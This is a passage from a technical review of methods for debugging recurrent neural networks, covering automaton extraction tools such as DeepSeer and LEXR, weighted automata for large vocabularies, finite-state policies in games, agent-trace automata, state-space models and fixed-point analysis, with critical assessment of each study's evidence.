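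Clicking on a state shows the words and phrases that often lead to it. In a network that detects toxic comments, clicking on state 39 showed "stupid" and "idiot". At that state, the network output "negative" 39,948 times and "positive" 5,046 times.

The user can also enter a sentence and see the network's answer after every word. DeepSeer gets these answers by feeding each hidden state to the output layer, without using the automaton. In a network that reads from left to right, each one is exactly the answer the network would give if the text ended there.

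A third view in DeepSeer lists "possible buggy patterns", which are state sequences that occur often in the training texts the network misclassifies and never in the ones it classifies correctly. For the toxic-comment network, these patterns included "!!!" and "???", which suggests that the network had linked punctuation to one of the labels.

This strict rule would miss the fault in the even-*a* network. The network misclassifies *aaa* but correctly classifies *aab*, and both strings have the state trace 0, 1, 2, 2. In general, replacing every *a* after the second with *b* turns a misclassified string into a correctly classified one with the same trace. If the training data contains these correctly classified strings, no state sequence occurs only in errors. PAFL's scores are less strict, because a transition can still be suspicious if the network correctly classifies some of the strings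 that use it.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often the abstraction and the network gave the same answer on test data. Agreement was 99.88 per cent for toxic comments, 97.04 per cent for a network that judges whether Quora questions are sincere, and 85.59 per cent for one that sorts news articles into four topics. Using more than 40 states made little difference.

These agreement figures, like the purity of DeepCover's states, mostly measure how well the final state predicts the answer, not whether the transitions between states are correct.

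The disagreement rates limit how many of the network's errors the abstraction can miss. The Quora network got 10.9 per cent of test questions wrong, and the abstraction disagreed with it on 3.0 per cent, so the abstraction must reproduce at least 73 per cent of the errors. The news network got 12.3 per cent of its articles wrong, but the abstraction disagreed with it on 14.4 per cent, so it could reproduce none of the errors.

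### The case of "quarters"

Wang and colleagues illustrate debugging with an imagined developer, Alice, who examines an insulting comment that the toxic-comment network classified as positive. The word-by-word outputs show that the network recognised the insult "ugly head" but switched to "positive" after "quarters". Alice searches the training data and finds "quarters" in 27 positive sentences and one negative sentence. She concludes that the network has learned a false association between "quarters" and positive comments, and plans to collect more data containing the word.

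The training data only weakly supports this conclusion. Of the 100,000 training sentences, 92 per cent are positive, so negative sentences are scarce for nearly every word. A word that appears in 28 sentences and has no connection to the label would, on average, appear in about 26 positive sentences and two negative ones. About a third of the time, it would appear in one negative sentence or none by chance alone.

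Alice could test her idea more directly by replacing "quarters" with another neutral word and running the network again. If the answer still switches to "positive" there, the network is probably losing information about the insult as it processes more words, whatever the next word is. In that case, more sentences with "quarters" would not help much. Alice also considers this explanation and plans to try an LSTM with attention, which lets a network use information from earlier words directly.

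### The user study

Wang and colleagues compared DeepSeer with LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the network's answers on inputs close to a given text. It then uses this model to score how much each word contributed to the network's answer for that text.

The participants were 28 graduate students at the University of Alberta, all with some background in machine learning. Fourteen used DeepSeer and 14 used LIME, and each worked with either the Quora network or the news network. Both groups could search and filter the training and test data. After a short tutorial, they had 30 minutes to explore the network and then 10 minutes to explain five of its errors.

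In the first task, DeepSeer users reported 53 correct insights about the network, and LIME users reported 21. The table shows the average results per participant for the five errors.

| | Quora: DeepSeer | Quora: LIME | News: DeepSeer | News: LIME | Both: DeepSeer | Both: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable explanations (of 5) | 4.3 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Words correctly blamed | 5.3 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
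| Words wrongly blamed | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 3.5 |

All three overall differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). Both groups took just over nine of the ten minutes allowed, so their times show little about which tool is faster. DeepSeer users found the work more mentally demanding (a median rating of 5 out of 7, compared with 4 for LIME), but 13 of the 14 said they would like to use DeepSeer in future.

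The result is more encouraging than that of Adebayo and colleagues, whose participants largely ignored the heat maps they were given. DeepSeer users clearly used what they saw. One explained that the word "football" led the network to predict sports, but that it moved to a state for world news at "UK" and stayed there. No LIME user described an error as a sequence of steps like this.

### What made the difference

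The scoring may have favoured DeepSeer. Two of the authors judged which explanations were reasonable after diagnosing the five errors themselves from the network's hidden states and the training data. Participants who could see the states had the same kind of evidence. DeepSeer users also often mentioned states in their answers to the first task, so if they did so again here, the authors could tell which tool they had used. It would be fairer to judge explanations against a fault the researchers had planted, or to test whether changing the blamed words corrects the network's answer.

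LIME is also a weak baseline for this purpose. It was not designed for recurrent networks, and it explains one input at a time, so it could give little help with the first task's questions about the network as a whole. Its scores can also be unreliable. Wang and colleagues attribute some of its wrongly chosen words to its simple linear model. The study therefore shows that DeepSeer works better than LIME, but any display of the network's progress through a text might also have worked better than LIME.

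It is even less clear that the state machine was responsible. DeepSeer users had the diagram, the pattern summaries and the word-by-word answers all at once. Wang and colleagues did not test a version without the diagram, but suggest doing so in future work. All 14 users found the word-by-word answers useful (median rating 7 out of 7), 11 found the diagram useful (median 6), and nine found the pattern summaries useful (median 6). Four users found the diagram at least slightly overwhelming.

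The ratings do not measure what helped people find the right explanation, but the quoted explanations also suggest that users may not have needed the states. A user who saw the network's answer change from "sports" to "world" at "UK" could have explained the football error without knowing about any state. Another user noticed that the network often began with the right answer and then changed to a wrong one, which the answers alone also show. The advantage over LIME was twice as large for the news network as for the Quora network, although the state machine was much less faithful to the news network. This comparison is rough, with about seven people in each group, but it does not suggest that the state machine's faithfulness mattered much.

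Other insights did not require the word-by-word answers. One participant reported that the news network often confused business with science, which a confusion matrix (a table that counts how often a network mistakes each class for another) shows directly. Five of the 14 DeepSeer users asked for more statistics of this kind.

The even-*a* network illustrates what a state diagram could add. On *aaa*, the network's answers after each symbol are "reject", "accept" and "accept". A developer who knows the specification can see that the third is wrong, but one who only looks for changes in the answer will miss the error, because the answer stayed at "accept" when it should have changed to "reject". The answers also describe only this string, whereas a developer can predict from the loop at state 2 that the network will accept every longer string of *a*'s as well. The study's second task was about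 single errors, so it did not test whether people can use a diagram to predict new ones.

A better experiment would give every participant the network's word-by-word answers, add the diagram for half of them, and ask both groups to predict the network's answers on new inputs. No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for recurrent networks. Nobody in the DeepSeer study retrained a network, so there is no evidence on whether the participants' suggestions, such as adding attention, would have corrected the errors.

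### Rules written as formulas

A diagram with 40 states takes effort to read, and some of the automata in earlier experiments had hundreds. Ghosh and Neider (2020), in *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, describe a network's behaviour by a formula instead. They use linear temporal logic, which engineers also use to write specifications for software and hardware. It adds four main operators to ordinary logic:

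| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X *p* | *p* holds at the next position |
| F *p* | *p* holds now or at some later position |
| G *p* | *p* holds from now on |
| *p* U *q* | *p* holds until *q* does |

The formula G(*a* → X *b*), for example, requires a *b* immediately after every *a*.

Ghosh and Neider's tool, LEXR, looks for a formula that describes which strings a network accepts. The user can limit the search to certain strings, such as those that start with a digit. LEXR proposes the smallest formula that fits all the examples so far and tests it on random strings. If the formula fails on a string, LEXR adds that string to the examples. With the settings used in the experiments, the first test uses 74 strings. If the formula passes, then with 95 per cent confidence it is wrong on less than 5 per cent of random strings, so rare faults can easily go unnoticed.

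The faulty even-*a* network has a short formula. It accepts a non-empty string if the string has no *a*, or has an *a* with another *a* somewhere after it:

$$G\,\neg a \;\lor\; F(a \land X\,F\,a)$$

A developer who reads this can see at once that the network does not count past two. But temporal logic cannot express the correct rule, because no formula can distinguish even from odd numbers of *a*'s in strings of arbitrary length. LEXR could therefore describe the faulty network exactly, but it could not give an exact description of a repaired one.

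Ghosh and Neider trained an LSTM on strings in which a *b* immediately follows every *a*. The network scored 100 per cent on its test set, but LEXR did not return G(*a* → X *b*), the formula for this rule. During its search, LEXR had found a string of 34 symbols that the network accepted even though a *c* followed the third *a*. LEXR instead returned G((X(*c* U *b*)) U (*b* ∨ *c*)), which has only seven distinct parts, but few people could identify the network's error from it.

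A network trained on a simplified version of the email task was 99.97 per cent accurate on about 3,800 test strings. A valid address could not start with a digit, so the right formula for strings that did was "false". LEXR instead returned a formula that requires a full stop five places after the first symbol, because it had found that the network accepted several addresses starting with a digit. It also found that the network accepted some addresses with two @ signs.

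The formulas were least reliable on the email questions that exposed faults, where a developer would need them most. On these questions, they were less accurate than automata extracted by an L* method that tests each proposed automaton on random strings. Those automata had more than 100 states on average, which made them too large to read. A formula can thus reveal a fault but be wrong about when it occurs.

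The formulas did better for a network trained on parentheses. Ghosh and Neider asked 12 questions about it, and the formulas were completely accurate on nine. On the other three, LEXR ran out of time and accuracy averaged 54 per cent. The largest formula had eight parts, while every automaton had at least 44 states on average.

But the comparison may make automata look worse than they should, because Ghosh and Neider seem to have made a mistake in adapting L* to answer restricted questions. One of the questions concerned an empty set of strings, for which the correct automaton has a single rejecting state. L* should propose this automaton immediately, and it did for one network. For another, the extraction ran out of time with an average of 81 states and 45 per cent accuracy.

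Ghosh and Neider assume that smaller explanations are easier to understand, but did not test this on people. The sizes of formulas and automata are also hard to compare, since a formula's size is its number of parts and an automaton's is its number of states. A formula also has no states for a developer to follow through an input one symbol at a time.

### Which tools still run

Wang and colleagues wanted to compare DeepSeer with tools made for recurrent networks. They tried several times to run LSTMVis and RNNVis on their networks but could not, because both tools depended on outdated versions of machine-learning software.

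LSTMVis should be easier to revive than RNNVis. Strobelt and colleagues separated the display from the network, so it only needs a file of hidden states, whatever software produced them. Strobelt's *LSTMVis* repository lists a later update to Python 3.7. As of October 2024, the code had last changed in November 2021 and 14 reported issues were still open, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The *RNNVis* repository of the user myaooo requires TensorFlow 0.12.1, which predates TensorFlow's first full release in 2017, and describes the project as "underdeveloped".

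DeepSeer's code is also public. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues' repository had six commits and no packaged release. It contains instructions for running the tool on the supplied networks and a separate folder for developers who want to use their own. LSTMVis, RNNVis and DeepSeer showed no sign of active maintenance in 2026.

Simple displays are easier to replace. A developer can colour text in a notebook with a small tool such as *textualheatmap*, although its code had also gone about two years without a change when Ecosyste.ms last checked. A few lines of code that run the output layer on each hidden state can produce the word-by-word predictions that DeepSeer's users rated highly.

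## Large vocabularies, agents and state-space models

DeepSeer's diagram has only 40 states, and it is readable partly because each arrow combines all the words that take the network from one state to another. A complete automaton needs a transition for every pair of state and word. With 40 states and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, that makes 1.2 million transitions, most of which never occur in the training data.

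The automata that exposed wrong rules in earlier experiments mostly read small alphabets, such as 28 characters or 29 types of log message. Query learning needs far more queries when the alphabet is a whole vocabulary. For 40 states and 30,000 words, L* could need up to about 48 million membership queries to fill its table.

### Words that the network rarely reads

Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) examined this problem in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, using an LSTM that sorts news headlines into seven topics. Their data contains 205,927 words, of which 20,317 are distinct, and they estimate that about half of the distinct words occur no more than twice. With 40 states, there are 812,680 possible pairs of a state and a word, so the data would cover only about a quarter of them even if every word occurrence revealed a new transition.

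Wei and colleagues extract a weighted automaton with one matrix per word. Each row of a matrix gives the probabilities of moving from one state to each state when the network reads that word. They estimate these probabilities from recorded moves, so a row is missing if the network never read the word in that state. If they fill missing rows with zeros, the automaton's weights tend to vanish on texts with rare words. Filling them with equal probabilities avoids this, but the automaton then loses the information about which state it was in.

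Their solution is to borrow moves from similar states. Let $T_{kj}$ be the number of recorded moves from state $k$ to state $j$ on the word, and $M_{ik}$ the distance between states $i$ and $k$. The missing row for state $i$ becomes

$$E_{ij} = \beta\,\frac{\sum_k e^{-M_{ik}}\,T_{kj}}{\sum_l \sum_k e^{-M_{ik}}\,T_{kl}} + (1-\beta)\,I_{ij}$$

where $I_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The automaton follows the borrowed moves with probability $\beta$ and otherwise stays where it is, because many words barely change the network's answer.

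In their example, the network has never read a certain word in state 3. In state 1 it read the word four times, moving once to state 1 and three times to state 2. In state 2 it read the word twice, moving once to state 1 and once to state 2. State 1 is closer to state 3, so its moves count double, which gives a ratio of 3 to 7 between moves to state 1 and moves to state 2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the missing row is 0.15, 0.35 and 0.5.

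Wei and colleagues improve the automaton further in two ways. They make it stay in its current state slightly more often on every word, which preserves information from earlier in the text. They also run the network on extra sentences, with some words replaced by synonyms or by a marker for an unknown word. The table shows how often the automaton and the network gave the same answer on test data, for the headline LSTM and for a second LSTM that detects toxic comments.

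| Method | News headlines | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rows filled with zeros | 26% | 57% |
| Missing rows filled with equal probabilities | 60% | 86% |
| Moves borrowed from similar states | 80% | 91% |
| Borrowed moves, staying more often | 82% | 92% |
| Borrowed moves, staying more often, extra sentences | 84% | 94% |

The slowest extraction took just over five minutes, so the method scales to a real vocabulary. But the LSTMs got 19 per cent of headlines and 10 per cent of comments wrong, and the best automata disagreed with them on 16 and 6 per cent. If those disagreements all fell on inputs the LSTMs got wrong, the automata would reproduce only about a sixth of the errors on headlines and 40 per cent of those on comments.

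Adding states does not necessarily help. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the extended version of the work, reports that agreement fell steadily as the number of clusters rose from 10 to 50 when missing rows were filled with zeros or equal probabilities. More states spread the same recorded moves over more rows, leaving more rows empty.

The method also clusters the network's output probabilities after each word rather than its hidden states. If the even-*a* network accepts with the same confidence in states 0 and 2, the method could not separate those states, however many clusters it used.

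### From "exercise" to "sports"

The extended version uses the matrices to score how much each word moves the network towards each topic. The score is the average change in the output probabilities, weighted by how often the network is in each state. The ten most influential words for health include "disease" and "cancer", but also "crackers", which a developer might want to check.

Comparing matrices also reveals words that have similar meanings but affect the network differently, such as "exercise" and "sports". The LSTM gave "exercise helps her age swimmingly" a 98.9 per cent probability of being about health. When "sports" replaced "exercise", it gave the sentence a 92.7 per cent probability of being about sport. This is the clearest case in this work of an automaton helping to find a questionable prediction that the network actually makes.

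However, the automaton may not have been necessary. Its states are groups of outputs, so a developer could directly measure the average change in the network's output on each word, much as RNNVis measures changes in hidden units. This would also avoid the problem of missing rows. For a rare word, most rows come from the filling rule, so the word's score depends more on that rule than on the network's behavior.

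### Intervals instead of symbols

Some networks read numbers such as temperatures or prices, which have no finite alphabet. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) label each transition of the automaton with an interval, such as 0 to 10. If the input is a vector, the label is a box with one interval per dimension. The user first divides the possible inputs into classes. The automaton has at most one transition per class from one state to another, so its size depends on the number of classes, not the number of possible inputs.

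The method then builds a prefix tree and merges its states much as Merrill and Tsilivis do, widening an interval whenever a new input of the same class follows the same path.

Slimi and colleagues tested it on versions of the seven Tomita languages in which negative numbers down to −10 replace one symbol and numbers from 0 to 10 replace the other. The automata had one to four states and a fidelity of 100 per cent for all seven networks. But the task is hardly more difficult than the original because there are only two classes of input, and Slimi and colleagues chose the boundary at 0 knowing it was correct.

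A faulty network might have learned a different boundary, such as 0.3 instead of 0. It would treat 0.1 as negative, although the partition puts 0.1 and 5 in the same class. If the recorded runs include numbers between 0 and 0.3, they may contain two sequences with the same classes but different answers, and the method cannot build a faithful tree from them. Slimi and colleagues take such a conflict as a sign that the partition is too coarse. But if the specification depends only on whether each number is negative, the conflict proves that the network has made an error. If no recorded run includes a number between 0 and 0.3, the fault will not appear in the automaton.

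Slimi and colleagues have not yet applied the method to a real task or used it for debugging. Applying it to text would be difficult because networks represent words as vectors that often have hundreds of dimensions. Even one cut per dimension would divide a 300-dimensional space into $2^{300}$ boxes.

### Machines that play games

In a video game, nearly every screen image can be a new symbol. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, therefore compress the images as well as the memory of a recurrent policy, a network that chooses a move at each step. They train one small network to turn the hidden state into a code of −1s, 0s and 1s and to reconstruct the hidden state from that code. They train another to do the same for the features that the policy extracts from the image.

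They insert both into the policy so that all information must pass through the codes. If the score drops, they train the combined network to imitate the original's choices. Each memory code then becomes a state, and each image code becomes a symbol. This gives a Moore machine, a finite automaton in which every state has an output, here a move in the game.

One Pong machine shrank from 373 states to three after minimisation and still achieved the maximum score of 21. In that machine, each image code leads to the same next state whatever the current state, so it needs no memory. The machines for Bowling and Freeway do not use the screen input. The Freeway policy always moves up and scored 21 points, compared with 30.3 for DQN, an earlier game-playing network. The machine shows a poor rule that the score alone does not reveal, although Koul and colleagues note that a list of the policy's moves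 would also have shown it.

In Breakout, the original network scored 773 points and the extracted machines scored between 377 and 423. After clearing the first board, a player has to press the fire button to continue, but the machines never did, and the game timed out. Koul and colleagues found that the codes reconstructed rare situations poorly, so the extraction introduced a fault that the network didn't have. Poor reconstruction could also hide a real fault of the network in a rare situation.

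People can misread an extracted machine even when it plays as well as the network. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that minimisation merges states from very different moments in a game, which makes a state's purpose hard to work out. They instead started from the unminimised machine and collapsed every unbranched sequence of states. For Pong, this left a single decision point, reached once per round, where the machine enters one of three loops.

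The loop the machine took depended on where the ball started, which differs slightly between odd and even rounds. The ball and the tips of the paddles were the parts of the image that most affected this choice, which could be mistaken for evidence that the policy was planning its shot. When Danesh and colleagues forced the machine always to take the same loop, it still won every point.

They repeated this pruning on seven Atari games without randomness, removing branches one at a time as long as the score did not fall. In every game they could remove all the branches, leaving a fixed sequence of moves that scored as well as the original machine. The games can therefore be won without using the screen, although the networks may still have used it. The result undermines explanations based on what the networks seemed to be responding to on the screen.

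The approach worked less well when the game was less predictable. For CartPole, where the player balances a pole on a cart, pruning left a readable machine that moves the cart left or right depending mainly on how fast the pole is falling. For Lunar Lander, at least 184 decision points remained after pruning. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes passed through mostly different states, so there was no compact machine to read.

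Danesh and colleagues' Lunar Lander results also show how missing transitions can affect minimisation. One machine had 1,389 states and 1,437 observation codes, so about two million transitions were possible, most of which cannot have occurred in the recorded landings. Minimisation reduced the machine to 19 states, but the average score fell from 205 to 147. The score probably fell because the algorithm can merge states whose recorded transitions do not conflict, even if the network would treat those states differently on unrecorded inputs.

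These machines revealed shortcuts in what the policies had learned, and gave reason not to infer too much from a small diagram. Neither study used a machine to correct a policy.

### Language models and their agents

Most large language models are transformers, which are not recurrent, but researchers have applied similar methods to them. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) limits what GPT-2 can write, either with an automaton or by keeping only the most likely next symbols, and then learns a probabilistic automaton by querying the constrained model. The limits keep the alphabet manageable, but the learned automaton describes GPT-2 only under those limits. The paper uses the automata to study statistical properties of the generated text, not to repair the model.

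*LUNA* (2023) builds an abstract state model from a language model's internal vectors and uses it to detect invented answers and unfamiliar inputs. In one example, the language model enters state 159 at the word "denser", and LUNA marks that state as abnormal. This shows a developer where the answer may have gone wrong but doesn't explain the cause.

Such a detector also has to improve on information that is easier to obtain. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first combined the signals available from a model's output, then added its hidden states, which raised the AUC by only 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. They did not test LUNA, but their result suggests that a detector based on hidden states can score well alone and still add little to those signals.

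Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build automata without using hidden states. They study agents, which are language models that carry out a task step by step with tools, and record only the type of each step, such as "search" or "edit". This leaves between 6 and 42 symbols. Their automaton has a starting state and one state per symbol, so its state records only the most recent action. With symbols *a* and *b*, it would be in the same state after *aa* and *aaa*, so it could not represent a fault in counting.

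Features of an agent's path through the machine predicted whether the task would fail, with an AUC of up to 0.94. On a set of software tasks, the AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.72 for simple statistics such as length and how often each action occurred. The advantage shrank to 0.02 when the comparison used a fuller set of statistics. When a monitor predicted failure about a third of the way through these tasks, it was right 86 per cent of the time, but 84 per cent of all runs failed.

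A single machine could also follow every recorded run of four different language models on the same customer-service tasks. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools and tasks shape these machines more than the model does. Such a machine can show an operator where agents get stuck, but it is poorly suited to finding a fault in a particular model.

### State-space models

Some newer language models are recurrent. A state-space model, in its simplest form, updates its hidden state and computes its output by

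$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

where training sets the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. It counts as recurrent because it computes each hidden state from the one before, although, unlike an Elman network, it does not apply tanh to the result. In Mamba, the best-known family of these models, $B$, $C$ and the size of each update step depend on the current input, so the model can control how strongly each word affects its memory. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) describes it as "a fully recurrent model".

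State-space models can have a much larger hidden state than the networks used in earlier extraction experiments. According to *GHOST* (2026), a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters carries about 100 megabytes of hidden state across 48 layers. That is roughly 25 million numbers, compared with 2,048 in the speech recogniser that DeepCruiser tested.

In theory, some modern recurrent models can follow automata exactly. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) proves that for every regular language, there is a four-layer RWKV-7 model that recognises it. The proof does not show that training would find that model, or that its hidden states would be easy to group.

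Evidence from trained models is mixed. Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, trained a simple state-space model until it reproduced every test sequence from a known Moore machine. They then compared clusters of its hidden states with the machine's states. The agreement was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. However, they clustered the hidden states using only the two directions in which they varied most, and states that overlap there may be separate in the full space.

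*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) reports a much closer match. On two tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, a linear classifier recovered the state of a known automaton from a trained network's hidden state more than 99.5 per cent of the time. The paper compares Mamba, LSTM and transformer versions of the network. But the classifier was trained with the correct automaton states as labels, which a developer looking for an unknown wrong rule does not have.

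No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have extracted an automaton from a trained Mamba-type model for any purpose. Recent work on language models and their agents monitors or describes behaviour, but none of it used an automaton to trace an error to its cause and repair the model.

### Putting a corrected automaton into a network

An ordinary recurrent network has no separate weights for the faulty arrow in the even-*a* automaton, but a developer can build a state-space model that does. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) gives the construction. Each state gets its own dimension, and each symbol gets a matrix that moves a 1 from the current state's position to the next state's. For the symbol *a*, the faulty and repaired matrices are

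$$A_{\text{faulty}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 1&0&0\\ 0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{repaired}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 1&0&1\\ 0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns stand for the current state (0, 1 or 2) and the rows for the next. The repair moves a single 1 in the last column, so that an *a* in state 2 leads to state 1, and changes nothing else.

Fishell and colleagues prove a similar result for models whose matrices do not change with the input. In such a model, a symbol adds the same vector to the hidden state regardless of what that state is, whereas an automaton's next state depends on both the symbol and the current state. They therefore give the model a separate input for every pair of state and symbol. This requires the input to include the automaton's current state at each step, which the usual form of the model does not provide.

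In their experiments, they used automata to initialize models before training. They converted each controller, which decides which of several users gets access to a shared resource, into a state-space model with some noise in the weights. They then trained the models on a harder task that also limits how far any user can get ahead of the average. No finite automaton can do this task exactly, because it requires keeping count over the whole history.

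The converted models began with an accuracy of 10 to 50 per cent. On average, they needed 243 fewer passes through the training data to reach 90 per cent than models with random starting weights. On one task with five users, the converted model was almost perfect after 300 passes, while the randomly initialised one had reached 60 per cent after 950.

A large alphabet is a problem here too, because the input matrix needs a column for every pair of state and symbol. Some of the larger tasks ran out of memory on a 10-gigabyte graphics card. For 40 states and 30,000 words, the matrix would hold 48 million numbers, nearly all for transitions that the training data does not contain.

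A developer could use the same procedure to repair a faulty network by extracting an automaton from it, correcting the automaton, converting it into a state-space model and training that model further. Nobody appears to have tried this. Fishell and colleagues started from automata for correct controllers. *DeepDFA* (2026) also puts automata into deep networks, but uses them to add rules written in temporal logic.

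The procedure would also replace the faulty network instead of repairing it. The new model would start with only what the automaton had captured, and even the best automaton for news headlines disagreed with its LSTM on 16 per cent of them. Further training might restore the lost accuracy, but it might also correct the original error on its own. To separate the effect of training from that of correcting the automaton, a developer could convert both the faulty and the corrected automaton into models, train both models on the same data, and compare how many of the original errors remain.

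## Debugging recurrent networks without an automaton

Extraction works best when a network's memory falls into a manageable number of groups. Some networks store quantities that vary continuously, and some faults lie in the training program, which an automaton does not describe. Developers can instead study how the hidden state changes at each step, trace a computation through the weights, prove properties of the network, or check the program that builds it.

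### Where the memory stands still

A fixed point is a hidden state that does not change when the network reads a constant input $x$:

$$h^* = g(h^*, x)$$

A fixed point is stable if nearby hidden states move towards it. Suppose the hidden states of the even-*a* network settle at one point for each abstract state. When reading *a* repeatedly, a correct network alternates between two points, while the faulty network settles at state 2. A developer who solves the fixed-point equation for the input *a* would therefore find a stable fixed point where there should be none. A correct network may have a fixed point between its two states, but it would be unstable.

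Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, used fixed points to work out how networks decide whether a review is positive. The equation rarely has a solution that anyone can write down, so they searched numerically. They started from hidden states that the network had visited and adjusted each one to minimise

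$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - g(h, 0) \rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of hidden units and an input of 0 stands for no word. They counted a point as fixed if $q$ fell below $10^{-8}$, and found about 500 such points per network.

The points lay along a curve, with positive predictions at one end and negative ones at the other. Words such as "amazing" moved the hidden state towards the positive end, words such as "horrible" moved it towards the negative end, and neutral words barely moved it. The position on the curve is a running score of positive and negative words. Researchers call such a curve a line attractor, because the hidden state returns to the curve from either side but stays wherever it lands along it.

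To measure how long the score lasts, Maheswaranathan and colleagues replaced $g$ near each fixed point with a linear approximation:

$$\Delta h_t \approx J_{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the displacement from the fixed point, and the two matrices contain the derivatives of $g$ with respect to the hidden state and the input. Each word multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector of $J_{\text{rec}}$ by the corresponding eigenvalue $\lambda$. If $|\lambda| < 1$, about 37 per cent of that displacement remains after $\tau = 1/|\ln|\lambda||$ words. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a memory $\tau$ of 9.5 words, and one of 0.999 gives about 1,000.

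In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction lasted about 1,000 words and the next two lasted about 100. The reviews averaged 175 words, so only a few directions could carry information from the beginning to the end of a typical review. A developer could use the same calculation to diagnose forgetting. If the slowest direction lasted only ten words, the network would forget the beginning of most reviews before reaching the end.

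### Why a running score defeats a finite automaton

Suppose an automaton divides the network's score into intervals one unit wide, and a mildly positive word adds 0.3. A deterministic automaton has one transition for that word in each interval, so it must always stay or always move. After ten such words the score has risen by 3, but an automaton that always stays shows no change, and one that always moves up an interval overstates the rise by 7. Narrower intervals reduce the error at each word but require more states, and the remaining errors still add up over a long review. An automaton that moves with a probability of 0.3 is right on average, but a developer can no longer follow a single state trace.

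More classes make the problem worse. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the stable points of a network that sorts texts into $N$ classes form a shape with $N-1$ dimensions. A grid with ten intervals per dimension has ten cells for two classes, 1,000 for four and a million for seven, although the network would not use all of them. This may be one reason DeepSeer's 40 states matched the two-class networks better than the four-topic news network.

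A running score also cannot explain how a network handles "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found that words such as "not" and "extremely" push the hidden state off the line. The state takes five to ten words to return, and until then the network responds differently to its input. When they removed the off-line directions at every step, the network lost its sensitivity to context but still added up positive and negative words.

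In the same study, an Elman network responded to "awesome" in nearly the same way whether or not "not" came before it. A developer could find this fault by running a few phrases through the network. On Yelp reviews, the network was 92.96 per cent accurate, slightly worse than a simple model that ignores word order (93.57 per cent) and well below a GRU (95.84 per cent). The analysis of the GRU suggests that the Elman network lacks a way to temporarily change how it processes the next words.

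An odd feature of the hidden state may also be useful, even if it looks like a bias that a developer should remove. The GRU's initial state lay far from the line, which made the network give extra weight to the first words of a review. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the part responsible for this, the network got 68 more test reviews wrong.

Unlike an automaton, the linear approximation cannot replace the network. It was off by about 10 per cent at each step, and these errors accumulated over a whole review, so it classified much worse than the LSTM. A developer who looks only at the main directions could also miss the weights responsible for an imprecise answer. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, studied networks that find rewards by keeping track of their own movement. Low-rank connections,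 which act along only a few directions, accounted for the main dynamics, but higher-rank connections supported precision and generalisation.

### A plan that fades

In circuit analysis, researchers look for the units and weights that carry out a computation, then change them to test the explanation. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board, which makes 9,600 numbers on the 10 × 10 boards used in training.

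Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by hand and found 59 that store the planned route. One channel, for example, has high values on the squares from which a box will be pushed right. When they erased what these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 route channels chosen at random. The recurrent weights extend the route square by square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target.

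This explanation led to the cause of the network's failures on large versions of a zigzag level. The network solved the level at sizes up to 15 × 15 squares but failed at every larger size. In the route channels, the plan grew weaker as it got longer and died out after 10 to 15 squares. Training on small boards had made the recurrent weights only as strong as short routes required.

Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.2, using no new training data. The network then solved the zigzag up to 25 × 25 squares, and another level that it had failed at 30 × 30 and 40 × 40. Scaling all the network's weights, or only those of the route channels, worked less well, which is evidence that the team had found the right weights. No experiment with extracted automata has traced a fault to particular weights and repaired it in this way.

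Even with this repair, the plan faded again on much larger levels, and a larger factor could trap it in a loop. The paper is inconsistent about the factor for the 40 × 40 level. The main text gives 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4. Here too, the regression check is missing, because Taufeeque and colleagues do not report whether the altered network still solved ordinary levels as often as before.

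The network sometimes makes the agent walk in a circle without touching a box, although the agent loses points with every step. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study of the same network, found that the plan improves much faster during these circles, which seem to give the network more time to plan. Someone who saw only the agent's moves, or a state machine built from them, could easily mistake the circle for a faulty loop.

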